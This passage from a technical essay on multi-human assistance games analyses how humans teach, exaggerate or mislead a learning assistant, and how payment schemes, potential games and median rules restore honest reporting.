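If the human and the robot share a payoff, a robot that expects noise has nothing to fear from a human who turns out to be strategic. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove this with two humans and two robots. H_0 is a human who acts as if alone, and R_0 is the robot's best response to H_0. H_1 is a human who does at least as well with R_0 as H_0 would, for example by teaching it, and R_1 is the best response to H_1. If U is the shared payoff,

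U(H_1, R_1) ≥ U(H_1, R_0) ≥ U(H_0, R_0) ≥ U(H_0, R_1)

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to its own human. The middle one holds because H_1 does at least as well as H_0 with the same robot, and whatever raises the human's payoff raises the robot's too. A teaching human therefore never hurts the naive robot R_0, but R_1 may do badly with a human who doesn't teach.

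Milli and Dragan tested this on the paths 60 people took through a grid where some tile colours were safe and others dangerous. Some people earned points only for themselves, and others knew that a learner would study their path. The robot that expected teaching was no better than the naive one at working out which colours were safe, even when people were trying to teach. One likely reason is that people differ in how much they teach. The researchers found that a model of humans can predict people's actions better and still lead the robot to worse conclusions about what they want, so low prediction error alone doesn't show that a model is safe to use.

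The middle inequality can fail when the humans have different payoffs. Human 1 changes behaviour to raise V_1, which may lower the sum the assistant maximises, as exaggeration does in the temperature game.

### Fooling a learner that expects noise

It is also easy to calculate how to mislead a learner of this kind. The feature-matching robot in the December paper by Fickinger and colleagues assumes that people choose a path τ with probability proportional to exp(ω · φ(τ)), where φ(τ) counts the features of the path and ω says how much each is worth. The robot fits one ω to all N demonstrations by maximum likelihood. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

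expected features under ω = [φ(τ_1) + … + φ(τ_N)] / N

The demonstrations therefore affect the robot only through their average features. Suppose human 1 wants the robot to take six of its ten steps on grass, and human 2 demonstrates three. If human 1 honestly demonstrates six, the average is 4.5. To raise the average to six, human 1 should demonstrate 2 × 6 − 3 = 9. If human 2 demonstrated only one, human 1 would need 11 but could demonstrate at most ten.

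With many features and a large grid, there are too many paths to try one by one. Fickinger and colleagues instead search over how often the demonstrator is in each cell and takes each action there. These frequencies satisfy linear equations, because a demonstrator who enters a cell must either leave it or stay. They then minimise a squared distance subject to linear constraints, which takes polynomial time.

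They tried this in a grid world with one honest and one strategic demonstrator. The solver quickly found the best misleading path, which differed from the path the strategic demonstrator would have taken alone and depended on what the honest one had done. With this method, the difficulty of computing a manipulation offers no protection, though some researchers had hoped it would in practice. However, the simulated manipulator knew the other demonstrator's path and exactly how the robot learns. A real user would usually have to guess both, and a bad guess could backfire.

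### How much a trusting assistant loses

In the temperature game, an assistant that trusts exaggerated reports still gets three quarters of the benefit it would get from honest ones. The expected total loss is 8/48 if it ignores the housemates, 4/48 if it trusts honest reports and 5/48 if it trusts exaggerated ones, the same as in the two-message equilibrium.

This result depends on there being only two housemates. The extra loss from exaggeration equals the average squared gap between a report and the truth, which for N housemates is

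(N − 1)² / (12N²)

For any N, honest reports lower the total loss by 1/12 compared with ignoring everyone. The share of this benefit that remains when people exaggerate is therefore (2N − 1)/N². An assistant that expects exaggeration can do better in a large household by asking only "cool or warm?" and interpreting the answers as 0.25 and 0.75.

| Housemates | Benefit kept by believing the reports | Benefit kept by asking "cool or warm?" |
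|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 56% | 75% |
| 5 | 36% | 75% |
| 10 | 19% | 75% |

Listening still never does harm in these cases, but only because reports must lie between 0 and 1. If neither the reports nor the temperature had limits, each of ten housemates would report a number ten times as far from 0.5 as their favourite is. The assistant would in effect add up their true differences from 0.5 instead of averaging them, and the expected loss would be nine times as large as if it had ignored everyone.

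The loss also stays small because a slightly wrong belief leads to a slightly wrong temperature. But when the assistant chooses between two very different outcomes, a wrong belief can change its decision. In the dial game, for example, the assistant's wrong belief about Ben's rule lowered the expected total payoff to 3.5, less than the 5 it could have had by ignoring the dial.

### Reasoning a few steps ahead

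A designer who sees people exaggerating can build that into the model of the human, one level at a time, as in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDPs. Economists call this level-k reasoning. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) mentions it as one explanation economists have given for why people in experiments miss the equilibrium. On this account, people think only a few steps ahead.

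In the temperature game, level-0 housemates report honestly and a level-1 assistant believes them. Level-2 housemates exaggerate, so someone whose favourite is 0.6 reports 0.7. A level-3 assistant corrects for this. It interprets 0.7 as 0.6, and 1 as 0.875, the average favourite of the people who would report 1. At level 4, a housemate at 0.6 offsets the correction by reporting 0.9. The expected total losses are:

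| Housemates | Assistant | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Believes the reports | 8.0/96 |
| Exaggerate (level 2) | Believes the reports | 10.0/96 |
| Exaggerate (level 2) | Corrects for level 2 | 8.3/96 |
| Exaggerate more (level 4) | Corrects for level 2 | 9.0/96 |
| Honest | Corrects for level 2 | 10.0/96 |

If the assistant has the right level, it does almost as well as with honest housemates. But correcting for exaggeration when people are honest does as much harm as believing people who exaggerate, so the naive assistant is no longer safer, though it was when the payoff was shared.

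Each level is a fixed rule, so the assistant's problem remains a POMDP, but the answer again depends on the level at which the designer stops. With several humans, the designer must also decide which level each person expects of the others. This choice makes no difference in the temperature game, where honest and exaggerated reports have the same average, but it could in other games.

With one human, the chain can end after a single round. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows this with a human and a robot who build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and each player adds one more. Shape A needs both of the new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A naive robot assumes that a human who wants B is equally likely to start with either. If the human places a block at the side, the robot's probability for A rises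 from b to

2b / (1 + b)

When b is below 1/3, the result is still below 1/2. The robot then puts its own block on top and builds B. If the human starts on top instead, the robot adds the side block and builds B again, so a human who wants A can do nothing to get it.

A strategic human can use the choice as a signal, by starting at the side for A and on top for B. A robot that expects this knows the goal at once. Signalling doesn't reduce the reward, because B can begin with either block. The paper proves that when every goal has a signal that loses no reward, a single round of best responses leads to an optimal pair of policies. To find the signals, its method has to assume a naive robot that occasionally makes mistakes. With b below 1/3, a naive robot that never made mistakes would build B whatever the human did, so the human would have no reason to prefer one signal over the other.

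The chain stops there because the human and the robot want the same shape, and neither can improve on a perfect result. The two housemates have no such stopping point, because at level 4 they still want to change the temperature, and a change that helps one may hurt the other.

### Noisy and strategic at once

Experiments suggest that people are both noisy and strategic. In human data that Zheng and colleagues use as a benchmark, people cooperated in 9% of prisoner's dilemmas when they knew there would be no further round, where defecting always gives a higher payoff. When there was a 75% chance of another round, they cooperated 38% of the time. Their mistakes also follow patterns. In rock-paper-scissors, 36 out of 90 players made moves that depended measurably on whether they had just won, lost or tied.

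A quantal response equilibrium combines noise and strategy. Each player i chooses action a_i with probability

σ_i(a_i) ∝ exp(β_i × v_i(a_i; σ_−i))

where v_i is the expected payoff of a_i when the others play their own noisy strategies σ_−i. This looks like the formula for a noisy human, except that the value of an action now depends on how everyone else behaves. At β_i = 0, player i chooses at random. As every β_i grows, the players' behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium.

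This also brings back the circular dependence between beliefs and strategies. Suppose Ben has β = 3 in the dial game, where turning up the dial lowers his payoff by 0.5. If he expects the assistant to ignore the dial, a keen Ben and a mild Ben each turn it up 18% of the time by mistake. The assistant learns nothing from this and is right to ignore the dial. If Ben expects the assistant to respond about half the time, a keen Ben almost always turns up the dial and a mild Ben does so half the time. On seeing the dial turned up, the assistant then believes Ben is keen with probability about 2/3, which makes it indifferent between responding and not, and so willing to respond half the time. Both are equilibria, so even an exact value of β does not determine what the assistant should infer from a turned-up dial.

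With one human who shares the robot's payoff, planning can still take this kind of behaviour into account. Malik and colleagues replace the maximum in their update with an average over the human's possible actions, weighted by the Boltzmann formula:

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ × Σ over a^H of π_H(a^H) × Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) × α_v(a^H)(s′, θ)

Here π_H(a^H) is the probability that the human picks a^H, given what each action is worth under the robot's plan. Like the original update, this one works only if the human knows the whole hidden state, so it doesn't extend to two housemates with private preferences.

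In quantal response equilibrium, the players also make their random choices independently. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, drop this restriction. They start from the correlated equilibrium, but let players gain slightly by disobeying the mediator. If ρ is the distribution of recommendations, then for every recommended action a_i and every alternative a_i′, it must satisfy

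Σ over a_−i of ρ(a_i, a_−i) × [R_i(a_i′, a_−i) − R_i(a_i, a_−i)] ≤ γ_{i,a_i}

The slack γ_{i,a_i}, which is not the discount factor, limits how much player i can give up by obeying the mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, a mediator who always recommends cooperation needs a slack of 2 for each player, since defecting would raise their payoff from 3 to 5. Many distributions may satisfy these conditions, and the model selects the one with the highest entropy, which is the closest to making all combinations of actions equally likely. Exactly one such distribution exists for each choice of slacks, so the model makes a single prediction, whereas the dial game had several equilibria.

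Zhao and colleagues fitted the model to twelve two-player games that other researchers had run with people. They measured the gap between predicted and observed frequencies by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect fit. The average was 0.0040, compared with 0.0093 for quantal response equilibrium. Part of this improvement comes from the new model's flexibility, since it has a separate slack for every action of every player, while quantal response equilibrium has a single β. With only one slack for all players and actions, the new model still scored 0.0072.

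The advantage was only 3% when language models played each other. For games between a human and an AI, the older model fitted 11% better, but no human actually played an AI. The researchers combined the separate choice frequencies of human and AI players as if the two had acted independently, which is what the older model assumes.

All these figures measure how well the models fit the data used to estimate them, not how well they predict new behaviour. The games also last one round and have known payoffs. An assistant would instead have to estimate both people's slacks and their preferences from the same actions, and someone who disobeys a recommendation may be careless or may want something else.

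## Conditions under which disagreement still leaves one decision problem

Neither housemate would exaggerate if each cared as much about the other's comfort as about their own. Payments can give selfish people the same incentive. Some games need no payments, because a single function already tracks what everyone stands to gain. In others, the assistant can commit to a rule under which no one gains by lying. In all these cases the humans still act strategically, whereas the noisy-human model assumes they don't.

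### Payments that make the housemates a team

Suppose the housemates measure comfort in euros and each receives the other's reported payoff as a transfer. The payoffs in the temperature game are losses, so "receiving" one means paying it. Human 1 pays (x − r_2)², which makes their total

−(x − θ_1)² − (x − r_2)²

This is largest at x = (θ_1 + r_2)/2. The assistant sets the temperature to the average of the reports, so human 1 gets this temperature by reporting θ_1 truthfully, whatever human 2 reports. For example, if θ_1 = 0.6 and r_2 = 0.5, a truthful report gives a temperature of 0.55 and a total loss of 0.005 for human 1. If human 1 reports 0.7 instead, they get their favourite temperature of 0.6 but pay 0.01.

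This restores the first premise of the one-human reduction, a shared objective, because when both housemates are honest, each one's total is the sum that the assistant maximises. The prisoner's dilemma changes in the same way if each player receives the sum of both payoffs. Each then gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one defects and 2 if both defect, so cooperating is best whatever the other does. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this is a different game with a different answer, not a faster way to solve the original.

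It also matters where the payments go. Each housemate pays (r_1 − r_2)²/4. If both payments leave the household, they cost it 8/96 on average, and the expected loss from the temperature itself is another 8/96. The total, 16/96, equals the housemates' expected loss if the assistant ignored them and always chose 0.5. If they pay each other instead, the two payments cancel and the incentive to exaggerate returns.

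They can avoid this by paying for the loss their report is *expected* to cause. In the temperature game, human i pays the other housemate (r_i − 1/2)²/4. This amount doesn't depend on the recipient's report, so the recipient can't influence it. If human 2 is honest, human 1 minimises

(r_1/2 + 1/4 − θ_1)² + (r_1 − 1/2)²/4

plus terms that human 1 can't affect, and the minimum is at r_1 = θ_1. All the money stays in the household, so the expected total loss is the planner's 8/96. But not everyone gains:

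| Housemate's favourite | Expected loss if both exaggerate, without payments | Expected loss with these payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4/96 | 0 |
| 0 or 1 | 10/96 | 12/96 |
| Average over all favourites | 5/96 | 4/96 |

Before learning their own preferences, both housemates would agree to the scheme, but a housemate who already knows that they like the room as warm as possible would rather keep the old arrangement.

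### Payments over many steps

*Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2012) extends such payments to sequential decisions. Each person has their own MDP, whose current state only they can see. A planner who knows all the MDPs asks each person to report their state at every step. With suitable payments, the planner's optimal joint plan is an equilibrium.

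If the planner pays each person the sum of the others' payoffs, it may need a lot of outside money. Suppose an assistant can run one errand a day for three people, who value their errands at 10, 6 and 4 euros, and each day's delay lowers an errand's value by 10%. The best order is from most to least valuable, for a total of 10 + 5.4 + 3.24 = 18.64 euros. Paying each person what the other two gain would cost 37.28 euros.

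*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) instead charges people for the harm they do to others. The other two errands would be worth 6 + 3.6 = 9.6 euros without the first person but are worth 8.64 with that person, so the first person pays 0.96. The second person delays only the third and pays 0.40 when served, and the third pays nothing. If the second person claimed a value of 11 to jump the queue, they would delay both of the others and pay 1.36. They would be left with 6 − 1.36 = 4.64 euros, compared with 0.9 × (6 − 0.40) = 5.04 for being honest and waiting.

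In their general model, private information can keep changing, and a fixed preference is a special case. They prove that honesty is best after every history, whatever the others' current private information, provided the others report honestly. Nobody ever does better by leaving, and the planner never needs outside money. The proof assumes that:

- a euro is worth the same to a person however much they have already paid;
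- people's private information is independent, and each person's payoff depends only on their own;
- everyone knows the payoff functions, the prior and how private information changes.

In this model, people only report and the planner makes every decision, but in an assistance game people also turn the dial themselves. According to Bergemann and Välimäki, a mechanism by Athey and Segal allows for such hidden actions. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) extends the idea of paying for expected harm to games with many steps and balances the budget, so no money enters or leaves the group. Its solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, as Csóka (2021) notes in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*. Honesty is therefore best if everyone expects the others to be honest. This guarantee is weaker than in the simplest scheme, where honesty was best whatever the other housemate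 reported.

Keeping people in a balanced scheme is harder. Bergemann and Välimäki explain that Athey and Segal do this for patient people whose private information changes so that its starting value eventually stops mattering. Someone who pays more this month can then expect to pay less in another. A housemate who always wants the room as warm as possible can't expect this, because their preferences are fixed.

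### Would people pay?

Companies that share an assistant for scheduling computing time could easily charge each other, and customers of a delivery service already pay. Families and friends probably wouldn't want to pay for every change to a setting.

Even where payments are acceptable, they maximise the sum in euros, which gives less weight to people for whom a euro matters more.

Small errors in the assumed value of money have a limited effect on honesty. If a euro matters λ times as much to human 1 as the designer assumed, human 1 reports the same number as a housemate who weights the other's loss λ times as much as their own. At λ = 1/2, human 1 exaggerates slightly. At λ = 2, the payments deter exaggeration too strongly, so someone whose favourite is 0.6 reports 0.57.

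The payment scheme is also vulnerable to secret agreements. Suppose the housemates' favourite temperatures are 0.2 and 0.8, and their payments leave the household. If they report honestly, the temperature is set to 0.5 and each pays 0.09. They could get the same temperature without paying by agreeing to both report 0.5.

### Games with a potential

A game has a potential if some function Φ of everyone's actions changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action:

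R_i(a_i′, a_−i) − R_i(a_i, a_−i) = Φ(a_i′, a_−i) − Φ(a_i, a_−i)

Here a_−i stands for the actions of everyone except player i. The players can have different payoffs, but one function, the potential, describes all their incentives. The simplest example is a shared payoff.

The temperature game has a potential too, if the assistant is committed to averaging the reports. It is

Φ = θ_1r_1 + θ_2r_2 − x², where x = (r_1 + r_2)/2

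Suppose again that θ_1 = 0.6 and r_2 = 0.5. If human 1 raises their report from 0.6 to 0.7, their loss falls by 0.0025. The potential Φ rises by the same amount, because θ_1r_1 rises by 0.06 and x², which is subtracted, rises by 0.0575.

If a coordinator chooses the plan that maximises the expected value of Φ, that plan is an equilibrium, because a housemate who could gain by leaving it would also raise the expected value of Φ, which is already at its maximum. Ui (2009) uses this connection in *Bayesian potentials and information structures* to study equilibria with private information through techniques developed for teams.

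A potential restores a single quantity to maximise and the players' willingness to follow the plan. If the potential covers every policy change in a multi-step game, it also restores the belief-based solution, because the coordinator can treat Φ as a team's payoff. A team always has an optimal plan that uses only the common belief and private information. No player gains by secretly deviating from that plan, so it is a belief-based equilibrium. The coin game showed that when players have different payoffs, such an equilibrium isn't guaranteed without a potential.

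But in the temperature game, this coordinator maximises the expected Φ by having both housemates exaggerate just as they would without it, although honest reports would give a lower total loss. The potential includes only the part of each person's payoff that they can change themselves, and leaves out their effect on other people's payoffs.

The difference can be much larger. Suppose four housemates split the heating bill equally. A housemate who turns up their radiator gains 2 in comfort and adds 4 to the bill, of which they pay 1. Each radiator turned up therefore raises the potential by 1, so the potential is highest when all four are up. Each housemate then gains 2 in comfort and pays 4, for a payoff of −2, whereas each would get 0 if all the radiators stayed down. In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential can be set to 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 for a lone defection and 3 for mutual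 defection, so maximising it selects mutual defection, which has the worst total payoff.

This loss is bounded in some classes of games. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two roads, one of which always takes an hour while the other takes a fraction of an hour equal to the share of traffic using it. Selfish drivers all take the second road and need an hour each, but an even split would reduce the average to 45 minutes. For road networks whose travel times rise linearly with traffic, the average travel time under selfish driving is never more than 4/3 of the optimum. A toll equal to the delay that a driver imposes on others produces the even split, so payments can correct for the delay that the potential omits.

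### Learning in partially observable potential games

Players in a potential game can reach an equilibrium without a coordinator. Each time a single player changes strategy to improve their own payoff, the potential Φ rises, and in a finite game it can't rise forever. The equilibrium they reach can depend on where they start. One of Garrido-Merchán's examples has two equilibria, with potentials of 2 and 3, and players who start badly can get stuck at the lower one.

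Two 2026 papers extend such results to players who can't see the whole state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies players who learn only from their own actions, observations and rewards. Each player controls a separate part of the state, but the rewards depend on all players. The game at each step has a potential, and old evidence loses influence, so the gap between two different beliefs shrinks by at least a fraction ρ with each new observation.

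The players remember only their last m observations and the actions between them. An equilibrium of this shortened game is nearly an equilibrium of the original, because with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, nobody can gain more than

8H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1)

by deviating, even with a perfect memory. For H = 50 and ρ = 0.5, this is about 0.04 with a window of twenty steps. With ten steps, it is 39 out of a possible total of 50, so it guarantees almost nothing. The shortened game is also only approximately a potential game, but its error shrinks at the same rate. Under some further conditions on how thoroughly the players explore, the learning algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium, and the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the number of players.

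The players in this model don't see one another's actions, so an assistant couldn't learn what anybody wants by watching them. Learning this way is the central feature of an assistance game.

*Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Yang and Doan, 2026) lets players share observations and actions. Each player compresses this shared record into a limited number of internal states and gradually improves its policy. After T rounds, the average amount a player could gain by deviating is at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus an error caused by the compression. When the compressed belief is close to the full one, the bound on this error shrinks with the square root of the gap between them, so quartering the gap only halves the bound. Fixed preferences can make the gap large, since a short memory may drop the one action that revealed what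 somebody wants. All three simulated environments use a common reward, so they don't test the method on players who disagree.

### How common are potentials?

A potential is plausible when people share some costs and otherwise care only about their own actions, as the housemates with separate radiators do. If each R_i is a shared term plus a term g_i(a_i) for that person's own action, then the shared term plus the sum of all the g_i is a potential. It also works for an assistant that maximises the sum of the N people's payoffs. When the assistant changes its action, that sum changes by N times the change in the potential, so any change that raises one raises the other.

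Rewards of this form are not sufficient in games with many steps when actions change the state, although Garrido-Merchán lists them as sufficient even if the personal term also depends on the state. In the earlier game, Ben wants to be in the same room as Ann, and Ann wants to be alone. If tomorrow's state records whether they are together, their rewards can depend on that state alone and so have the required form. But the game has no equilibrium unless they randomise, whereas a finite potential game always has an equilibrium without randomising. Jordan and Kamgarpour rule out such cases by giving each player a separate part of the state and requiring a potential for the rewards at each step.

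Conflicts in which one person seeks what another avoids have no potential. Smaller departures from an exact potential Φ matter less, because if each person's gain from a deviation differs from the change in Φ by at most ε, nobody can gain more than ε by leaving the plan that maximises Φ. But even when ε is small, the resulting equilibrium can be bad for everyone.

### Choosing the median

A person's preferences are single-peaked if the options lie on a line and, on either side of their favourite, they like options less the further away they are. Preferences in the temperature game are single-peaked. Suppose the assistant commits to choosing the median of r_1, r_2 and the fixed number 1/2.

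Human 1 can get any temperature between human 2's report, r_2, and 1/2, but none outside that range. An honest report gets human 1 their favourite temperature if it lies in the range, and otherwise the nearer end, which is the best available. Reporting honestly is therefore human 1's best strategy whatever human 2 reports.

Under the median rule, a housemate has no reason to misreport even after overhearing the other's report. With the question "cool or warm?", honest answers are an equilibrium only if the housemates don't know each other's answers. Someone whose favourite is 0.6 would say "cool" after overhearing the other say "warm", because the assistant would then choose 0.5 instead of 0.75.

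This restores the fourth premise, that everyone knows the rules in use. The assistant knows what a report means without computing an equilibrium or guessing how many steps ahead people think.

The expected loss has two parts:

1. With probability 1/2, the favourites are on opposite sides of 1/2. The assistant chooses 1/2, and the expected total loss is 1/6.
2. With probability 1/2, they are on the same side. The assistant chooses the one closer to 1/2, so only the other housemate loses anything, and the expected loss is 1/24.

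The average loss is 5/48, the same as when both housemates exaggerate to an assistant that believes them. The loss is slightly lower in the best equilibrium with messages, and it is 4/48 for the planner who knows both preferences. The median rule therefore ensures that neither housemate loses by being honest in this game, but it doesn't make them more comfortable on average.

The assistant also has to stay committed to the rule when it knows another choice would give a higher sum. If the reports are 0.7 and 0.9, the rule requires 0.7, although 0.8 would give a higher sum. If the assistant switched to 0.8, people would again have a reason to exaggerate. A designer who wants honest reports therefore can't build an assistant that always maximises the sum given what it has learned.

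With an odd number N of housemates, the assistant could take the plain median of their reports. This keeps 3/(N + 2) of the benefit that averaging honest reports has over ignoring everyone, or 60% for three people and 27% for nine. That is slightly better than believing exaggerated reports but worse than asking the yes-or-no question, which keeps 75% in its honest equilibrium.

### What the median leaves out

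The rule ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose human 1's favourite temperature is 0.9 and human 2's is 0.5, and human 1's losses count nine times as much. The median is 0.5, with a weighted loss of 1.44. The temperature that minimizes the weighted loss is 0.86, with a loss of 0.144. If the assistant asked how much each person cares to correct for this, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate. But the rule doesn't require comparing people's payoffs, and behaviour can't provide that comparison anyway.

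Fickinger and colleagues don't assume single-peaked preferences in their December paper, because the rewards for real tasks often have several peaks. Even a preference about temperature can have two. Suppose human 1 likes 0.3 best, for sleeping under a thick blanket, and 0.7 next, for sleeping without one, but dislikes anything in between. If human 2 reports 0.7, human 1 does better by also reporting 0.7, which leads to 0.7, than by honestly reporting 0.3, which leads to 0.5.

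Small departures from single-peaked payoffs, such as a slight second peak, matter little. If a person's payoffs differ by at most ε from single-peaked ones, reporting the peak of the single-peaked version gives them a payoff within 2ε of what the best possible report would give.

For people sharing an assistant, the condition is most plausible for a single setting, such as temperature, volume or the length of a summary. Housemates could each report their favourite temperature once, and the assistant could then keep to the median. But most tasks involve several choices at once. Taking separate medians for temperature and humidity works if each person's favourite humidity doesn't depend on the temperature, but many people tolerate damp air better in a cool room. Plans for a house in Minecraft don't fall along a single scale, so they have no median.
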